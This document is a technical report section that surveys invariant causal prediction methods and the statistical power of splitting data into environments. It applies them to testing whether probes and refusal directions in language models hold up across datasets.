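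Cancellation can hide a cause when an intervention sets a variable to its usual mean. Suppose A and B both cause Y with coefficient 1, and B equals −A plus noise that has the same distribution as A. The direct influence of A on Y then cancels its influence through B. If one environment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0, Y has the same distribution in both as in the undisturbed environment, so the empty subset passes and ICP returns no causes. The theorem excludes this case because 0 is the usual mean of both variables.

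Another theorem in the paper needs an intervention on only the youngest direct cause of Y, the one that influences no other direct cause. Every other direct cause must directly influence this variable, and the non-zero coefficients must come from a distribution with a density, which rules out exact coincidences. An environment that changes the variable's mean or noise level is then enough to identify all the direct causes with probability 1, even if the researcher doesn't know which variable was changed. An intervention on an effect of Y rules out only that effect.

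Hidden variables that influence both the predictors and Y make the ordinary test invalid. Peters and colleagues show that two environments can still identify the causes of Y if the second adds independent noise to the predictors in every direction. The test then requires a grid search over coefficients, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of predictors.

For a language model, these results suggest that one new dataset could replace many edits of single features, if it shifts the candidate features by unrelated amounts. But a dataset that differs in so many ways may also differ in how its labels arise, which would violate the condition on Y. Testing every subset also takes a lot of computation. Twenty candidate features have about a million subsets, so researchers have to limit the size of the subsets or screen the features first.

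### Removing environmental features in rounds

A similar assumption helps when the search for invariant features has to consider mixtures rather than a list of candidates. *Iterative Feature Matching* (Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues, 2021) starts from the classification model behind the IRM threshold, with d_e environmental features. In that model, the environmental features in any one environment all have the same variance and are uncorrelated given the label. Chen and colleagues instead allow an arbitrary covariance matrix of bounded size and add a random matrix GGᵀ, where the entries of G are independent standard normal draws, fresh for each environment. Every environmental direction then differs between any two environments in its variance or in its covariance with some other direction, though its variance alone may be the same in both.

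This assumption alone does not help IRM. With d_e environments or fewer, and linearly independent means, Chen and colleagues prove that some purely environmental direction still satisfies the IRM constraint. Their own method also tests more. It compares the whole covariance matrix of the features given the label, and works as follows:

1. Split the environments into separate groups.
2. In the first group, find the projection with the most dimensions whose covariance given the label is the same in every environment of the group.
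3. Search inside that projection with the next group, and continue until only r dimensions remain, where r is the number of invariant features, which the researcher has to know.
4. Fit a classifier to what remains.

The invariant features match in every environment, so the largest matching projection keeps them. With high probability, each round removes at least about half of the remaining environmental dimensions, so the number of rounds grows with log d_e. Chen and colleagues give the total number of environments as O(log d_e). That total assumes the size of each group is nearly constant, although their proof lets the size grow with log d_e too.

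A rough count of equations and unknowns shows what each group of environments contributes. A k-dimensional false subspace within d environmental dimensions has k(d − k) free coordinates. Matching its covariance across E environments imposes (E − 1)·k(k + 1)/2 equations. With 64 environmental features and four environments per group, the largest false subspace that can survive by this count has 25 dimensions after the first group, 9 after the second, 3 after the third and none after the fourth, for a total of 16 environments.

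If the search matches all 16 environments at once, a false subspace of up to 6 dimensions can survive. Ruling out even a single false direction with a joint search would take 65 environments. The joint search can fit its subspace to all the environments together. The search in rounds discards 39 of the 64 environmental dimensions before using the second group, so a subspace fitted to all 16 environments will probably not lie inside what remains.

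Chen and colleagues prove that the rounds succeed, but they support their case against joint matching only with a similar counting argument. Their experiments don't show that joint matching does worse, either. They trained a three-layer network on noisy images of handwritten digits from 12 environments, using a version of the method adapted to neural networks. Matching all environments at every layer gave a test accuracy of 77.9%, compared with 75.5% for separate groups and 56.1% for IRM.

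The same paper describes a method that needs only two environments. For one class, it subtracts the covariance matrix in the second environment from the covariance matrix in the first. The invariant part cancels, and the difference spans the environmental directions, which the method then removes. Chen and colleagues call the method "extremely brittle" because it depends so heavily on their data model. With finite samples, for example, the invariant part never cancels exactly, so every direction looks at least slightly environmental.

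Feature matching also requires that the invariant features have the same distribution given the label in every environment. Suppose one dataset contains blatantly harmful requests and another contains borderline ones, but the chance of refusal at each projection on a refusal direction is the same in both. The refused prompts in the first dataset will still have larger projections, so feature matching would reject this sound direction. But ICP needs environments that shift the causes in this way, since otherwise the empty subset may pass.

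### A condition on differences in place of a count

*Causality Pursuit from Heterogeneous Environments via Neural Adversarial Invariance Learning* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2024) gives a condition that does not specify a number of environments. Its method, FAIR, selects from a list of variables, as ICP does. FAIR requires only that the average of Y given the selected variables be the same in every environment, so the noise can vary between environments and the relation can be nonlinear.

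Let S* be the invariant set that the method should find. The condition is that whenever adding a set S to S* would bias a pooled regression, the average of Y given S differs between at least two environments. Two environments are enough if this average differs between them for every such S.

In the example with X₁ and X₂, the harmful sets are {X₂} and {X₁, X₂}. The coefficients of both sets differ between the two environments, so FAIR identifies X₁ from the same data from which ICP identified no variables. The empty subset still passes, but FAIR doesn't select it because it chooses the passing set that predicts best.

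FAIR avoids the IRM threshold because it has far less freedom to fit the environments. A search over mixtures can adjust d_e coordinates until a false direction looks stable. A list of p variables has only 2ᵖ subsets, and regression determines the coefficients for each, so one more environment can rule out all the harmful subsets. Gu and colleagues say their framework covers variable selection, not general representations. To use it on activations, a researcher would need a list of candidate directions, at least some of which are free of environmental features.

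FAIR trains a predictor together with one critic for each environment. Each critic is trained to predict the predictor's errors using only the variables that the predictor uses. If it succeeds, a penalty is added to the predictor's loss. With an ideal critic, the penalty is half the average squared gap between the prediction and the environment's average of Y at each value of the selected variables. The gap is squared before averaging, so errors at different values cannot cancel, as they can in the relaxed form of IRM.

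How much the environments differ still matters. Gu and colleagues prove that FAIR works if the penalty's weight is at least eight times the largest bias-to-variation ratio of any harmful set. This ratio is the squared bias the set causes, divided by how much its predictions vary across environments. When the environments are similar, the predictions vary less, so the ratio is larger and the penalty needs more weight. In small samples, the error bound grows with that weight.

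For causal graphs, the paper also describes what FAIR finds when there are too few environments. It keeps the direct causes of Y, any effects of Y that the environments have not yet disturbed, and the other direct causes of those effects. In one example with eleven variables, three are direct causes of Y. With only the undisturbed environment, FAIR's target set has eight variables, and it shrinks to six, four and finally three as three more environments are added. For FAIR to keep only the direct causes, the environments have to disturb every direct effect of Y that isn't downstream of another direct effect.

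FAIR returns too many variables when ICP returns too few. If the assumptions of both methods hold and data are unlimited, every variable ICP returns is a direct cause, and FAIR returns all the direct causes, possibly along with other variables. If both methods then return the same variables, those are exactly the direct causes.

Under stronger assumptions, even one environment can be enough. If the researcher knows that Y depends linearly on its causes, FAIR can test whether the errors correlate with non-linear functions of the selected variables. A false variable whose relation to Y is non-linear will fail this test. In the example with X₁ and X₂, all relations are linear and Gaussian, so the test would not detect a false variable.

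### Enough information can still be hard to use

*Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization* (Gu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) examines how hard it is to find the answer when two environments contain enough information to determine it. An algorithm is given the exact covariances from both environments, so there is no sampling noise. It must decide whether any set of variables has the same non-zero regression coefficients in both.

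This problem is NP-hard, even for linear relations. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can solve every case in time polynomial in the number of variables. The problem stays hard even when the heterogeneity condition removes any ambiguity about the answer, and even when every wrong set fails by a wide margin. Gu and colleagues show that, unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee even a reasonable prediction error for this problem, whereas fast approximate methods predict well in ordinary regression with many irrelevant variables.

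A proposed compromise penalizes each variable according to how much predictions vary across environments when it is included. It computes this variation from sets of at most k variables. A small k keeps the amount of computation low, but the method then finds the invariant solution only if the variables have a suitable low-dimensional structure. FAIR replaces the search over subsets with gradient descent, which worked well in practice but is not guaranteed to find the best set.

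These are worst-case limits on searching for a set. Checking a given set takes one regression per environment, so the limits do not affect a test of an explanation that the researcher fixed in advance.

The 2025 paper also gives a version of the X₁ and X₂ example in which two environments are not enough. In this version, c is ½ in the first environment and 2 in the second, so the coefficient on X₂ alone is 0.4 in both. X₂ therefore passes FAIR's test, as does X₁. Choosing the better predictor does not help, because both have an average squared error of 0.5. ICP's stricter test rejects X₂ because the error variance falls from 0.8 to 0.2. Gu and colleagues note that such coincidences rarely occur when environments arise from interventions on the predictors.

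### Comparing environments in pairs

ICP and FAIR both assume that no environment changes how Y depends on its causes. As long as this holds, disturbing more of the other variables usually helps. In *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022), Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf instead assume that any variable may change how it depends on its direct causes, but that only a few do so between one environment and the next. They call each such dependence a mechanism and try to recover the direction of every arrow in the causal graph.

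Suppose X₁ causes X₂, and only the distribution of X₁ changes. The distribution of X₂ given X₁ stays the same, so the true graph explains the data with one change. Under the reversed graph, both the distribution of X₂ and the distribution of X₁ given X₂ change. The graph with fewer changes is the right one. If both mechanisms in the true graph change, or neither does, counting changes can't identify the right graph.

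One existing method pools the data from all environments, labels each sample with its environment, and tests whether each conditional distribution depends on the label. With many environments, almost every mechanism has changed somewhere, so almost every test finds a dependence and the direction of the arrows stays unknown. This can happen even when only a few mechanisms differ between any two of the environments.

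Perry and colleagues therefore compare environments two at a time. For each candidate graph, their Mechanism Shift Score counts the conditional distributions that change, over all variables and all pairs of environments. They prove that no candidate scores lower than the true graph. Other graphs may tie with it, but ties become less likely as environments are added. Suppose each mechanism differs between two environments with probability ρ. If M graphs fit the data from a single environment equally well, then with n environments the true graph has the lowest score on its own with probability at least

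1 − M·(1 − ρ(1 − ρ))^(n/2),

where n/2 is rounded down.

Three variables that are all connected give six candidate graphs. For a probability of 95%, this bound requires 34 environments if ρ is ½, and 102 if ρ is 0.1 or 0.9. These numbers are probably higher than necessary, because the exponent counts only n/2 pairs while the score uses all n(n − 1)/2. But they still show that the method works best when mechanisms change neither too rarely nor too often.

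Simulations with six variables and error-free tests followed the same pattern. As the number of environments grew, the pairwise method recovered the whole graph, while the pooled method recovered no more than it could have from one environment. With real statistical tests, pooling made few mistakes but determined far fewer arrows than the pairwise method with strict yes-or-no tests. The pairwise method made more mistakes, but this difference disappeared in larger samples.

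A researcher testing a probe on ten datasets can use the same idea and compare the datasets in pairs. One test across all ten may show that the relation between projection and label varies, but not where. If a single dataset is responsible, only the 9 of the 45 pairwise comparisons that include it should fail. If the failures are spread over many pairs, the direction is the more likely problem. However, each comparison uses less data, and 45 tests produce more chance failures than one.

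### Learning the partition from the data

All these methods need to know which environment each example came from. *ZIN* (Lin, Tan and colleagues, 2022) proves that when nobody recorded this, an algorithm cannot infer the environments from the inputs and labels without further assumptions or information. Its example has two binary features, a binary label and two equally large environments. The entries show how often each feature agrees with the label.

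| Process | X₁, first and second environment | X₂, first and second environment | X₁, pooled | X₂, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X₁ is invariant | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% | 75% | 85% |
| X₂ is invariant | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% | 75% | 85% |

In both processes, the two features' errors are independent given the label, so the pooled data have the same distribution. An algorithm given only these data must return the same answer for both processes, and that answer will be wrong for at least one. If the data also record each example's environment, the algorithm can detect which feature changes. By the general theorem, any such pooled distribution can also come from another process with different invariant features.

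Some methods infer environments by assuming, for example, that an ordinary classifier relies mainly on environmental features. One such method scored 67% on test digits when shape was the invariant feature, as the method assumed, and 18% when colour was the invariant feature.

An unrestricted choice of partition can also make an invariant feature fail the test. Suppose X₁ is the invariant feature, and an algorithm puts all the examples where X₁ agrees with the label into one environment and the rest into another. X₁ then agrees with the label 100% of the time in the first environment and 0% in the second. Researchers create the same problem when they group prompts by whether a probe classified them correctly.

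Lin and colleagues avoid this by using additional information Z about each example, such as time, location or other metadata. Their method uses Z alone to assign examples to a chosen number of environments. It searches for the assignment under which refitting the classifier in each environment improves predictions the most, while training the representation to make that improvement small. They derive necessary and sufficient conditions on Z for the method to identify the invariant features.

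Z could be a prompt's source, date, topic or template. A random ID would be no more useful than a random split, and response length is unsafe here too, because it may be an effect of refusal. Peters and colleagues leave open whether splitting a single dataset by something like topic would help ICP identify the causes.

The table gives the number of environments for each result, where p is the number of predictors and d_e is the number of environmental features. All the numbers are for unlimited data from each environment. The 95% probability in the Mechanism Shift Score row reflects randomness in which mechanisms change.

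| Result | What it assumes | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| ICP, single interventions | Linear Gaussian system with no hidden variables; environments disturb each predictor separately and never act on Y | p + 1 |
| ICP, simultaneous interventions | The same system; one environment disturbs the noise of all predictors by independent random amounts | 2 |
| ICP, youngest direct cause | The same system without exact coincidences; every other direct cause has an arrow into the disturbed one | 2 |
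| Iterative feature matching | Covariances of environmental features vary randomly in every direction; invariant features have the same distribution given the label | On the order of log d_e, times further logarithmic factors |
| Subtraction of covariances | The same as for iterative feature matching, with an exact match of the invariant part | 2 |
| FAIR | A list of variables; every set that would bias the prediction relates differently to Y in at least two environments | No fixed number; 2 can be enough |
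| FAIR with a known linear relation | False variables leave errors that correlate with non-linear functions of the selected variables | 1 can be enough |
| Mechanism Shift Score | Few mechanisms change between any two environments; no hidden common causes within an environment | Grows with the number of candidate graphs; at most 34 for six graphs, ρ = ½ and 95% probability |
| Pooled data with no record of environments | No further assumptions or information | No amount of data is enough |

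## Statistical power: number, depth and fineness of splits

Those theorems give the number of environments needed when each one has unlimited data. A real study can use only a limited number of inputs, because each one takes computation to run and often a person to label. The researcher can divide those inputs between two very different environments, among fifty similar ones, or something in between. A few environments with many inputs each are best for exposing a failure the researcher already suspects, while many small ones are better for estimating how well an explanation holds across contexts in general.

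Figures without a named source are this report's own calculations from standard formulas, for tests at the 5% level. A test with 80% power detects a failure of the stated size four times in five.

### Depth and sample size

In the three-variable example, X₂ is an effect of Y, and its coefficient for predicting Y depends on the noise scale e. The coefficient is 0.667 at e = 1 and 0.889 at e = 2. An estimate from n samples has a variance of about v/n, where v is 0.222 in the first environment and 0.099 in the second. To detect a difference Δ between two coefficients with 80% power, each environment needs

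n = 7.85 · (v₁ + v₂) / Δ²

samples. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 is the cut-off for a 5% test and 0.84 is the margin that raises the power to 80%. For e = 1 and e = 2, this gives about 50 samples per environment. The table keeps the first environment at e = 1 and varies the second.

| e in the second environment | Coefficient on X₂ | Difference from e = 1 | Samples per environment for 80% power |
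|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.708 | 0.041 | 2,000 |
| 1.25 | 0.758 | 0.091 | 390 |
| 1.5 | 0.818 | 0.152 | 130 |
| 2 | 0.889 | 0.222 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 30 |

The required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a shallow shift takes a very large sample to detect. With 2,000 samples divided equally between e = 1 and e = 1.1, a researcher has only a 51% chance of detecting that X₂ is unstable. With e = 1 and e = 2, a hundred samples in total give an 80% chance.

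Of the differences between two datasets, only the shift in the misleading feature gives the test power. If e is the same in both, Δ is zero and no sample is large enough, even if the datasets differ in topic, length and style.

### The cost of a finer split

To compare K environments at once, a researcher can take each environment's coefficient, square its distance from the overall average, divide by its sampling variance, and add up the results. If the true coefficients are equal, this sum follows a chi-square distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. If they differ, the sum is larger on average by an amount called the noncentrality:

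λ = N·s²/v,

where N is the total number of inputs, s² is the variance of the true coefficients across environments, and v is as before. Dividing the same inputs more finely leaves N unchanged, but the test has more random variation to contend with, so it needs a larger λ. For 80% power, λ has to be 7.85 with 1 degree of freedom and 16.24 with 10. If eleven environments show no more variation than two did, the test therefore needs about twice as many inputs.

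However, a finer split may reveal more variation. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly along a known axis, such as prompt length, and the coefficient rises linearly along it. A split at the median captures 75% of the variance in the coefficient, and the rest remains within the two halves. With K equal groups, the share captured is 1 − 1/K².

| Environments | λ needed for 80% power | Share of variation kept | Inputs needed, relative to a median split |
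|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.85 | 75% | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9.63 | 89% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 11.94 | 96% | 1.19 |
| 11 | 16.24 | 99% | 1.56 |
| 21 | 20.96 | 99.8% | 2.01 |

Two or three groups are enough here, and adding more loses more power than it gains. It is better still not to split at all, and instead to fit a regression that lets the coefficient change steadily along the axis. This uses all the variation along the axis and only 1 degree of freedom, so it needs only three quarters as many inputs as the median split. *Statistics in Psycholinguistics* also warns against splitting a continuous predictor in two, which lowers power to 0.57 in its example.

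If the researcher does want two groups, inputs in the middle of the range are the least useful. Comparing the top third with the bottom third and discarding the rest keeps 89% of the original variation, which is more than a median split keeps using all the data. Collecting new inputs only at the two ends of the axis is four times as efficient as a median split.

These savings depend on knowing the axis and on the coefficient moving in one direction along it. If the coefficient rises to a peak in the middle and falls again symmetrically, the two halves have the same average coefficient, so a median split does not detect the variation.

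Pooling can hide a failure in the same way. Suppose that prompts with a projection of 3 on a refusal direction lead to refusal at these rates:

| | Everyday questions | Requests for code |
|---|---|---|
| English | 90% | 60% |
| French | 60% | 90% |

With equal numbers in each cell, the rate is 75% for English, for French, for everyday questions and for code. The direction therefore passes a test that splits by language or by subject. Only the four separate cells show that the relation is unstable. When the researcher doesn't know where a failure might lie, a fine split protects against cancellation, with only the modest loss of power shown in the second table. Merging two groups that shift the same way loses little power.

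Peters and colleagues argue that pooling environments is safe for the true causes, because the relation between the causes and Y is the same in every environment and so also in any mixture of them. They suggest deciding how to pool beforehand if each environment clearly has enough data, and otherwise trying several ways of pooling with a stricter significance level to allow for the extra tests.

### Splits that break a true relation

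Some splits make a sound explanation fail the test, and more data makes the failure more certain. Suppose Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are independent Gaussians with variance 1. The true relation has slope 1 and intercept 0. Splitting the data at X = 0 leaves both values unchanged, but after a split at Y = 0, the regression of Y on X has slope 0.53 in both halves, with intercept 0.83 where Y is positive and −0.83 where Y is negative. A few dozen samples are then enough to reject the true relation.

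Splitting at Y = 0 selects on the noise. In the positive half, a sample with a very low X must have a large positive noise term, since otherwise Y would be negative. The noise therefore correlates with X inside each half, although the two are independent overall.

The equivalent mistake with a language model is to split prompts by the output that the explanation is supposed to account for. If a researcher puts refused prompts in one environment and answered prompts in another, the refusal rate is 100% in the first and 0% in the second at every projection onto the refusal direction, so no refusal direction could pass. A less obvious version is to sort prompts by how strongly the full model prefers the right answer, then test whether a circuit predicts that preference equally well in the strong and weak groups. Keeping only the prompts that the model answers correctly also selects on the output,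 and it distorts a comparison if the researcher filters one dataset but not the other.

Peters and colleagues require that a splitting variable not be an effect of Y. Their guarantee holds for any function of a variable that meets this rule, so a researcher can split by date as coarsely as decades or as finely as days. They expect the test to have more power when the splitting variable is not a direct cause of Y. For a refusal direction, this favours splitting prompts by source rather than by their projection onto the direction, because a narrow band of projections leaves little variation from which to estimate the projection's relation to Y.

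### False alarms when there are many environments

A test at the 5% level rejects a sound explanation one time in twenty. Ten independent tests at that level reject it at least once with probability 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A researcher who discards any direction that fails in at least one of ten environments would therefore lose about 40% of the sound directions.

ICP handles this with a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For each subset of variables, it compares each environment with all the others combined. It rejects the subset only if at least one comparison has a p-value below α/E, where E is the number of environments. With ten environments and α = 5%, the threshold is 0.5%. The chance of rejecting the true set is then at most 5%, even if the comparisons depend on each other.

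ICP needs no further correction for the number of subsets, although there may be thousands, because its guarantee holds as long as the true set passes, even if the test wrongly rejects other subsets.

The correction makes individual failures harder to detect. At the 0.5% level, 80% power requires a noncentrality of 13.3, compared with 7.85 at the 5% level, so each comparison needs about 70% more data. A single chi-square test across ten environments requires a noncentrality of 15.7, so comparing each environment with the rest needs less data if one environment is responsible for the whole failure. The joint test is better if the failure is spread out. For example, if half the environments lie slightly above the average and half lie equally far below it, the ten corrected comparisons together have only about 50% power with the amount of data that gives the joint test 80%.

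Social scientists have long experience with tests across many groups. They ask whether a questionnaire measures the same trait in the same way in every country, a property called measurement invariance. A country corresponds to an environment, the trait to the internal quantity, and an answer on the questionnaire to the behaviour. Sokolov (2019), in *Sensitivity of Goodness of Fit Indices to Lack of Measurement Invariance*, sets out three levels:

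- Configural invariance means that the same questions reflect the same trait in every country.
- Metric invariance means that the slope between trait and answer is also equal.
- Scalar invariance means that the intercept is equal too, or for answers on a short scale, the thresholds between them.

If a probe has metric but not scalar invariance, its slope is the same in every dataset but its intercept is not. A given increase in the projection then has the same meaning in every dataset, but no single threshold works for all of them.

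Marsh (2016), in *What to do when scalar invariance fails*, notes that tests of measurement invariance usually fail when there are many groups. One reason is that exact models can fail because of real differences too small to matter. *Approximate Measurement Invariance* reports the argument that this happens often, and that researchers then make long series of adjustments that may fit chance patterns. Another reason is the number of pairwise comparisons, which reaches 1,770 with 60 groups. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* points out that this number grows quickly as groups are added, and that false findings of difference increase with it.

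The standard chi-square test can also find differences that don't exist. Sokolov describes simulations by Rutkowski and Svetina in which it did so among 10 to 20 groups whose data they had generated to be perfectly invariant. Before using any test, a researcher can check for this by simulating data with an exactly stable relation and the planned number of environments, and counting how often the test rejects.

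Many survey researchers instead measure how much an index of fit worsens when they force the groups to share the same slopes or intercepts. One widely used limit is a fall of 0.01 in the comparative fit index, which measures how much better the model fits than one with no relations among the variables. That limit came from simulations with two groups. For slopes in 10 or 20 groups, Rutkowski and Svetina proposed 0.02 with one method of estimation and 0.004 with another. In Sokolov's simulations, which had 10 to 50 groups and 81 combinations of conditions, the index generally separated perfect invariance from large failures but sometimes missed small ones. The effects of the number of groups, the size of the failure and other errors in the model were often non-linear and multiplied each other, so Sokolov advises great caution even with the cut-offs the paper recommends. Kim, Cao and colleagues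 (2017), in *Measurement Invariance Testing with Many Groups*, similarly found that five methods performed reasonably well in simulations if the researcher used a suitable criterion of fit. For probes and circuits, these results are a reason not to borrow a cut-off from a study with a different number of environments.

Another approach, the alignment method, allows some parameters to differ and looks for the solution with the most invariance. It needs large groups. *IRT studies of many groups* reports that its bias grows with more groups, smaller groups and more non-invariance. For 60 groups, simulations gave satisfactory results with 1,000 people per group and at most 20% of parameters non-invariant. The method also assumes that most questions work the same way in every group. If most questions shift by the same amount and only a minority are stable, it identifies the shifting questions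 as the invariant ones. A researcher who compares several candidate directions and treats the majority pattern as the stable one would make the same error.

### What a pass is worth

A test that finds no difference may have had too little data. With 50 samples each from e = 1 and e = 1.1, the test misses the instability of X₂ 93% of the time. If a pass only means that the test did not reject, using less data makes a pass more likely.

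Equivalence testing reverses the burden of proof. The null hypothesis is that the relation differs between environments by more than a tolerance the researcher sets in advance, and the explanation passes only if the data reject this hypothesis. For two environments, a simple version computes a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the coefficients and requires the whole interval to lie within the tolerance. An explanation whose true difference exceeds the tolerance then passes at most 5% of the time.

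Showing that a coefficient is stable takes much more data than exposing a deep failure. In the three-variable example, the coefficient on X₁ is 1 in every environment, and its estimate from n samples has a variance of 1/n. With a tolerance of 0.1, X₁ cannot pass if each environment has fewer than about 540 samples, because the interval is too wide to fit within the tolerance. An 80% chance of passing takes about 1,700 samples per environment. With a tolerance of 0.05, the same chance takes about 6,900. The 50 samples that were enough to reject X₂ between e = 1 and e = 2 are far too few to show that X₁ is stable.

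Jiang, Mai and Yuan (2017), in *Advances in Measurement Invariance and Mean Comparison of Latent Variables*, describe an equivalence test for several groups at once, which builds on the chi-square statistic:

1. Choose the largest acceptable misfit, ε₀, where 0 would mean that the restricted model fits perfectly.
2. Multiply ε₀ by the total sample size minus the number of groups. The result is the noncentrality that the statistic would have if the misfit were exactly ε₀.
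3. Find the value that a chi-square variable with this noncentrality falls below only 5% of the time.
4. Accept the groups as equivalent if the observed statistic is below that value.

A researcher can also solve for the misfit that would put the observed statistic exactly at the test's cutoff, which Jiang and colleagues call the minimum tolerable size. Someone who cannot accept a misfit that large should not claim invariance.

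The same calculation works for coefficients. Suppose a researcher estimates the coefficient on X₁ in ten environments with 200 samples each, and the chi-square statistic is 9, exactly its average under perfect invariance. An ordinary test finds no sign of a difference. But the borderline noncentrality is 11.4, so the data cannot rule out a standard deviation of 0.075 in the true coefficient across environments. With 2,000 samples per environment and the same statistic, the limit would be 0.024.

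Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that any choice of tolerance is partly arbitrary. They relate it to cut-offs that survey researchers already use for model fit, but loosen these because they are too strict for this purpose. *Evaluating Equivalence Testing Methods for Measurement Invariance* (2020) compared equivalence tests with the chi-square test and with changes in fit indices. Only the unadjusted equivalence test kept its error rate below the nominal level, but it needed larger samples or wider tolerances for adequate power. The paper advises against an adjusted version that others had designed to improve power.

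Interpretability has no conventional tolerances, but a researcher could derive one from the intended use. For example, if a monitor built on a probe still works when the refusal rate at a given projection moves by five percentage points, five points is a defensible tolerance. The researcher can then use it to calculate how many inputs each environment needs.

### Environments as a sample of contexts

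So far, the researcher has cared about particular environments, but often the claim is broader, for example that a direction tracks refusal for user requests in general. The environments are then a sample from a population of contexts, and statisticians treat them as random rather than fixed. Muthén and Asparouhov (2018), in *Recent Methods for the Study of Measurement Invariance With Many Groups*, compare the two treatments using survey data from close to 50,000 people in 26 countries. The alignment method treats the countries as fixed, while a two-level model treats them as draws from a larger population.

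Suppose a researcher measures some score for an explanation in K random environments, with n inputs in each. Let τ² be the variance of the true average score between environments, and σ² the variance between inputs within an environment. The variance of the overall average is

τ²/K + σ²/(Kn).

More inputs per environment reduce only the second term. If τ is 0.1 and σ² is 0.25, 1,000 inputs give a standard error of 0.047 when divided into 5 environments of 200, and 0.021 when divided into 50 environments of 20. With 5 environments, even unlimited inputs would reduce the standard error only to 0.045.

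Treating the inputs as independent hides this problem. With 5 environments of 200 inputs each, a researcher who ignores the environments calculates a standard error of 0.016, about a third of the correct value. A test of whether the average score differs from a benchmark then gives a false alarm 51% of the time instead of 5%, even though differences between environments account for only 4% of the total variance. *The generalizability crisis* argues that psychologists often make this mistake. They treat participants as a random sample but seldom do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalize over those too.

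Westfall, Kenny and Judd (2014), in *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, show what follows for experiments where every participant sees the same stimuli. As the number of participants grows, power typically approaches a ceiling below 100%, and the sample of stimuli determines how low that ceiling is. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*, plot the power to detect a medium-sized difference between two conditions, each with its own stimuli. Their settings imply these ceilings for an unlimited number of participants:

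| Stimuli in total | Share of variance due to stimuli | Highest possible power |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 30% | 20% |
| 8 | 10% | 46% |
| 32 | 30% | 70% |
| 32 | 10% | 99% |

The power of a study that tests a probe on eight prompt templates has a similar ceiling, even with thousands of names and objects to fill them. When each dataset has its own prompts, the prompts are nested within the datasets. Judd and colleagues show that in nested designs, adding lower-level units such as prompts cannot raise power above a ceiling, while adding higher-level units such as datasets raises it towards 100%. Fifty paraphrases of five basic templates are therefore closer to five environments than to fifty, if most of the variation is between the basic templates.

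They also advise that adding to the smaller of two samples usually raises power more, as does adding to whichever sample varies more. Choosing very similar stimuli raises power too, but limits the conclusion to stimuli of that kind. In interpretability, nearly identical templates likewise give precise results about a narrow claim.

Experiments on people mostly support spreading the budget, with diminishing returns. *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* calculates how many participants are needed to detect a 10% difference between populations with 80% power. The number falls from 450 with one stimulus to 300 with two, but only to 205 with sixteen. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, resampled eight large sets of reaction times with the total number of trials fixed. For most of the 19 effects, many participants with few trials each gave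 more power than the reverse. *Power, Dominance, and Constraint* likewise concludes that adding participants gives the greatest power.

*Balance of power* found the opposite in simulations of an effect that depends on the phase of a cycle. For a moderate effect in idealized data, power was 23% with 30 participants and one session each, and 34% with 15 participants and two sessions each. This is probably because some quantities are hard to estimate at all from a few trials. When the quantity is an average score, errors from small samples cancel out over many environments. Errors in a fitted direction or a circuit may not, because a search on twenty inputs can return something different in kind from what a search on two hundred would find. Using many small environments therefore helps most clearly when the researcher has already fixed the explanation being tested.

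New environments also cost something to build. If a new environment costs as much as c extra inputs, the most precise average for the money comes from

n = (σ/τ)·√c

inputs in each. With the values above, σ/τ is 5. If writing a new template takes as much effort as running 100 inputs, the best size is 50 inputs per environment. When environments differ more from each other, τ is larger and the best size is smaller.

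An explanation can do well on average but fail badly in a few contexts, so a researcher may want to know the share of contexts in which it fails. If the explanation passes in all of K randomly drawn environments, that share is at most 1 − 0.05^(1/K) with 95% confidence. This limit is 26% for 10 environments, and lowering it to 5% takes 59.

This assumes that the tests detect every failure. If each test has only 80% power, the limit for 10 environments rises to 32%. False alarms are also a problem, because a sound explanation passes all of 59 tests at the 5% level only 5% of the time. A Bonferroni correction for 59 tests raises that chance to about 95%, but each environment then needs more than twice as many inputs to keep the same power.

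The next table divides 1,000 inputs in four ways, again with τ = 0.1 and σ² = 0.25. The last column gives the smallest deviation from a fixed benchmark that the test would detect with 80% power in any single environment, after a Bonferroni correction.

| Environments × inputs | Standard error of the average | Largest share of failing contexts if all pass | Smallest detectable deviation in one environment |
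|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 200 | 0.047 | 45% | 0.12 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.035 | 26% | 0.18 |
| 20 × 50 | 0.027 | 14% | 0.27 |
| 50 × 20 | 0.021 | 6% | 0.46 |

The third column assumes that the test detects every failure, which becomes less plausible further down the table. With 50 environments of 20 inputs each, the test would miss most moderate failures, so 50 passes would be little evidence that there are none.

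An estimate of the average combines all the inputs, so using small environments doesn't make it less precise as long as there are many of them. A test of one suspected failure can only use inputs from environments where the suspected feature relates differently to the target, and its power depends on the square of the shift in that relationship. Fifty randomly chosen topics would poorly test whether a truth probe actually tracks how common a statement is, because each topic might contain only a few rare truths and popular misconceptions.

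The formulas for random environments also assume that the environments are drawn from a population, but nobody has a list of all the contexts in which people use a language model, so researchers usually take the datasets that exist. If these datasets resemble each other more than real contexts do, the estimate of τ will be too small and the limit on failures will be too low.

### How much data a search needs

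Fitting a probe or an invariant predictor takes data as well as environments. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2021) derives how many samples are sufficient for ERM and for IRM, a number that depends on the kind of shift.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change between environments but the average of Y given the whole input stays the same. ERM and IRM then both converge to the right predictor. For a large set of H candidate predictors, the number of samples needed is proportional to log(2H/δ) for ERM and log(4H/δ) for IRM, where δ is the accepted probability of failure. With a million candidates and δ = 5%, the difference is 4%. A researcher who knows that the environments differ only by covariate shift gains nothing from IRM and can pool them.

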